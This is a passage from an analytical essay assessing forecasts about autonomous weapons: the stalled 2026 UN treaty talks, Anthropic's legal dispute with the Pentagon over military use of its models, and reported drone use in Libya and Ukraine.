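Russell had hoped to persuade the major powers that a ban was in their own interest. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less secure, because others could acquire them cheaply. The same reasoning applies to tiny drones, which would also help weak countries and terrorists most, but it is weaker for autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which only rich countries can afford and which those countries expect to help them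 win.

A group that met at Tegmark's house in Boston in late 2019 considered a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons below a certain size and explosive charge and permit larger ones. There was a precedent from 1868, when countries meeting in St Petersburg banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought the compromise would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to press constantly against the limit and a black market to appear. A size limit would deal with cheap mass killing but do almost nothing about accidental escalation, because large weapons are the most likely to start a war between major powers.

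António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set a deadline of 2026 for starting negotiations on a treaty. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting them before a conference in Geneva that November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

| When | What the proposed text committed countries to do |
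|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| The final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and delegates heard that its representatives had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States. The talks will continue until 2028, and the result may not be binding.

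Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen less favourably. Campaigners were angry. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups had framed the subject as "an existential debate". They urged quick action before the weapons became too common to regulate easily, which repeats the 2015 letter's argument about spread rather than predicting extinction.

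Russell expected supporters of a treaty to turn instead to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. He cited the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after talks elsewhere had failed. But a majority can't make the countries with the most advanced weapons join a treaty. The test ban treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

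### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments failed to agree on limits, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use its technology for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After months of negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

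The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed three similar pro-government decisions since 2018.

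Anthropic says it objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough to be used in them safely. This objection is narrower than the signatories', might lapse as AI improves, and does not concern extinction. The company's refusal also can't prevent the weapons from being built as long as the Pentagon can find another supplier.

The case is better evidence about competition. The majority accepted as reasonable Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Vinge, Chalmers and Omohundro had all predicted that governments would see caution as a military handicap. A government acted on that view, and a court upheld the action. The evidence is limited because the dispute is about what the military may do with a model, and an army could reject a supplier's restrictions on use and still test its own systems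 thoroughly.

### The forecasts and the wars since

The signatories were right that the weapons were feasible within years. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer revealed the Kargu, a small armed drone. A later version is the size of a dinner plate, flies at 90 miles per hour and carries three pounds of explosives. In November 2017 the Russian ambassador told Russell in Geneva that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

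A 2021 UN report described the use of Kargu drones in Libya the year before, against retreating fighters who were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Russell treats this as an autonomous attack, but the words he quotes are less definite, because a human operator can also engage someone remotely. If he is right, the drones attacked their intended targets, which is not the failure Human Rights Watch had feared. The wrong lay in pursuing men in full retreat.

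There is little evidence about the later use of autonomous weapons. In November 2026, ABC News reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in select instances in conflict zones, but not widely. Activists have an incentive to publicise such attacks, so their claim that there have been few is fairly credible. But they could be missing some, since an army need not disclose how a drone chose its target. The director of Stop Killer Robots spoke more broadly of the battlefield use of "AI in the targeting cycle", which can include software that only suggests targets to a person.

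The forecast of an arms race looks largely correct. Russell wrote in 2022 that more than a dozen countries were working on highly capable autonomous weapons for air, land and sea, and the record in Geneva suggests that the strongest of them don't want restrictions. It is harder to show that each country is building faster because of the others, as it would in an arms race.

Autonomous weapons have not become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", as the letter predicted. Cheap armed drones have become a main weapon in the war in Ukraine, but people have flown most of them. The parts for autonomous weapons were available, and armies on both sides had strong reasons to remove the pilots, because the enemy could jam their radio links. The signatories gave no date for their forecast, so it may still come true. The spread of piloted drones makes this more likely, because new software could make many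 of them autonomous.

Autonomous weapons have not caused the backlash against AI that the letter's signatories feared. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed such weapons, but people who oppose them have kept using AI for other purposes.
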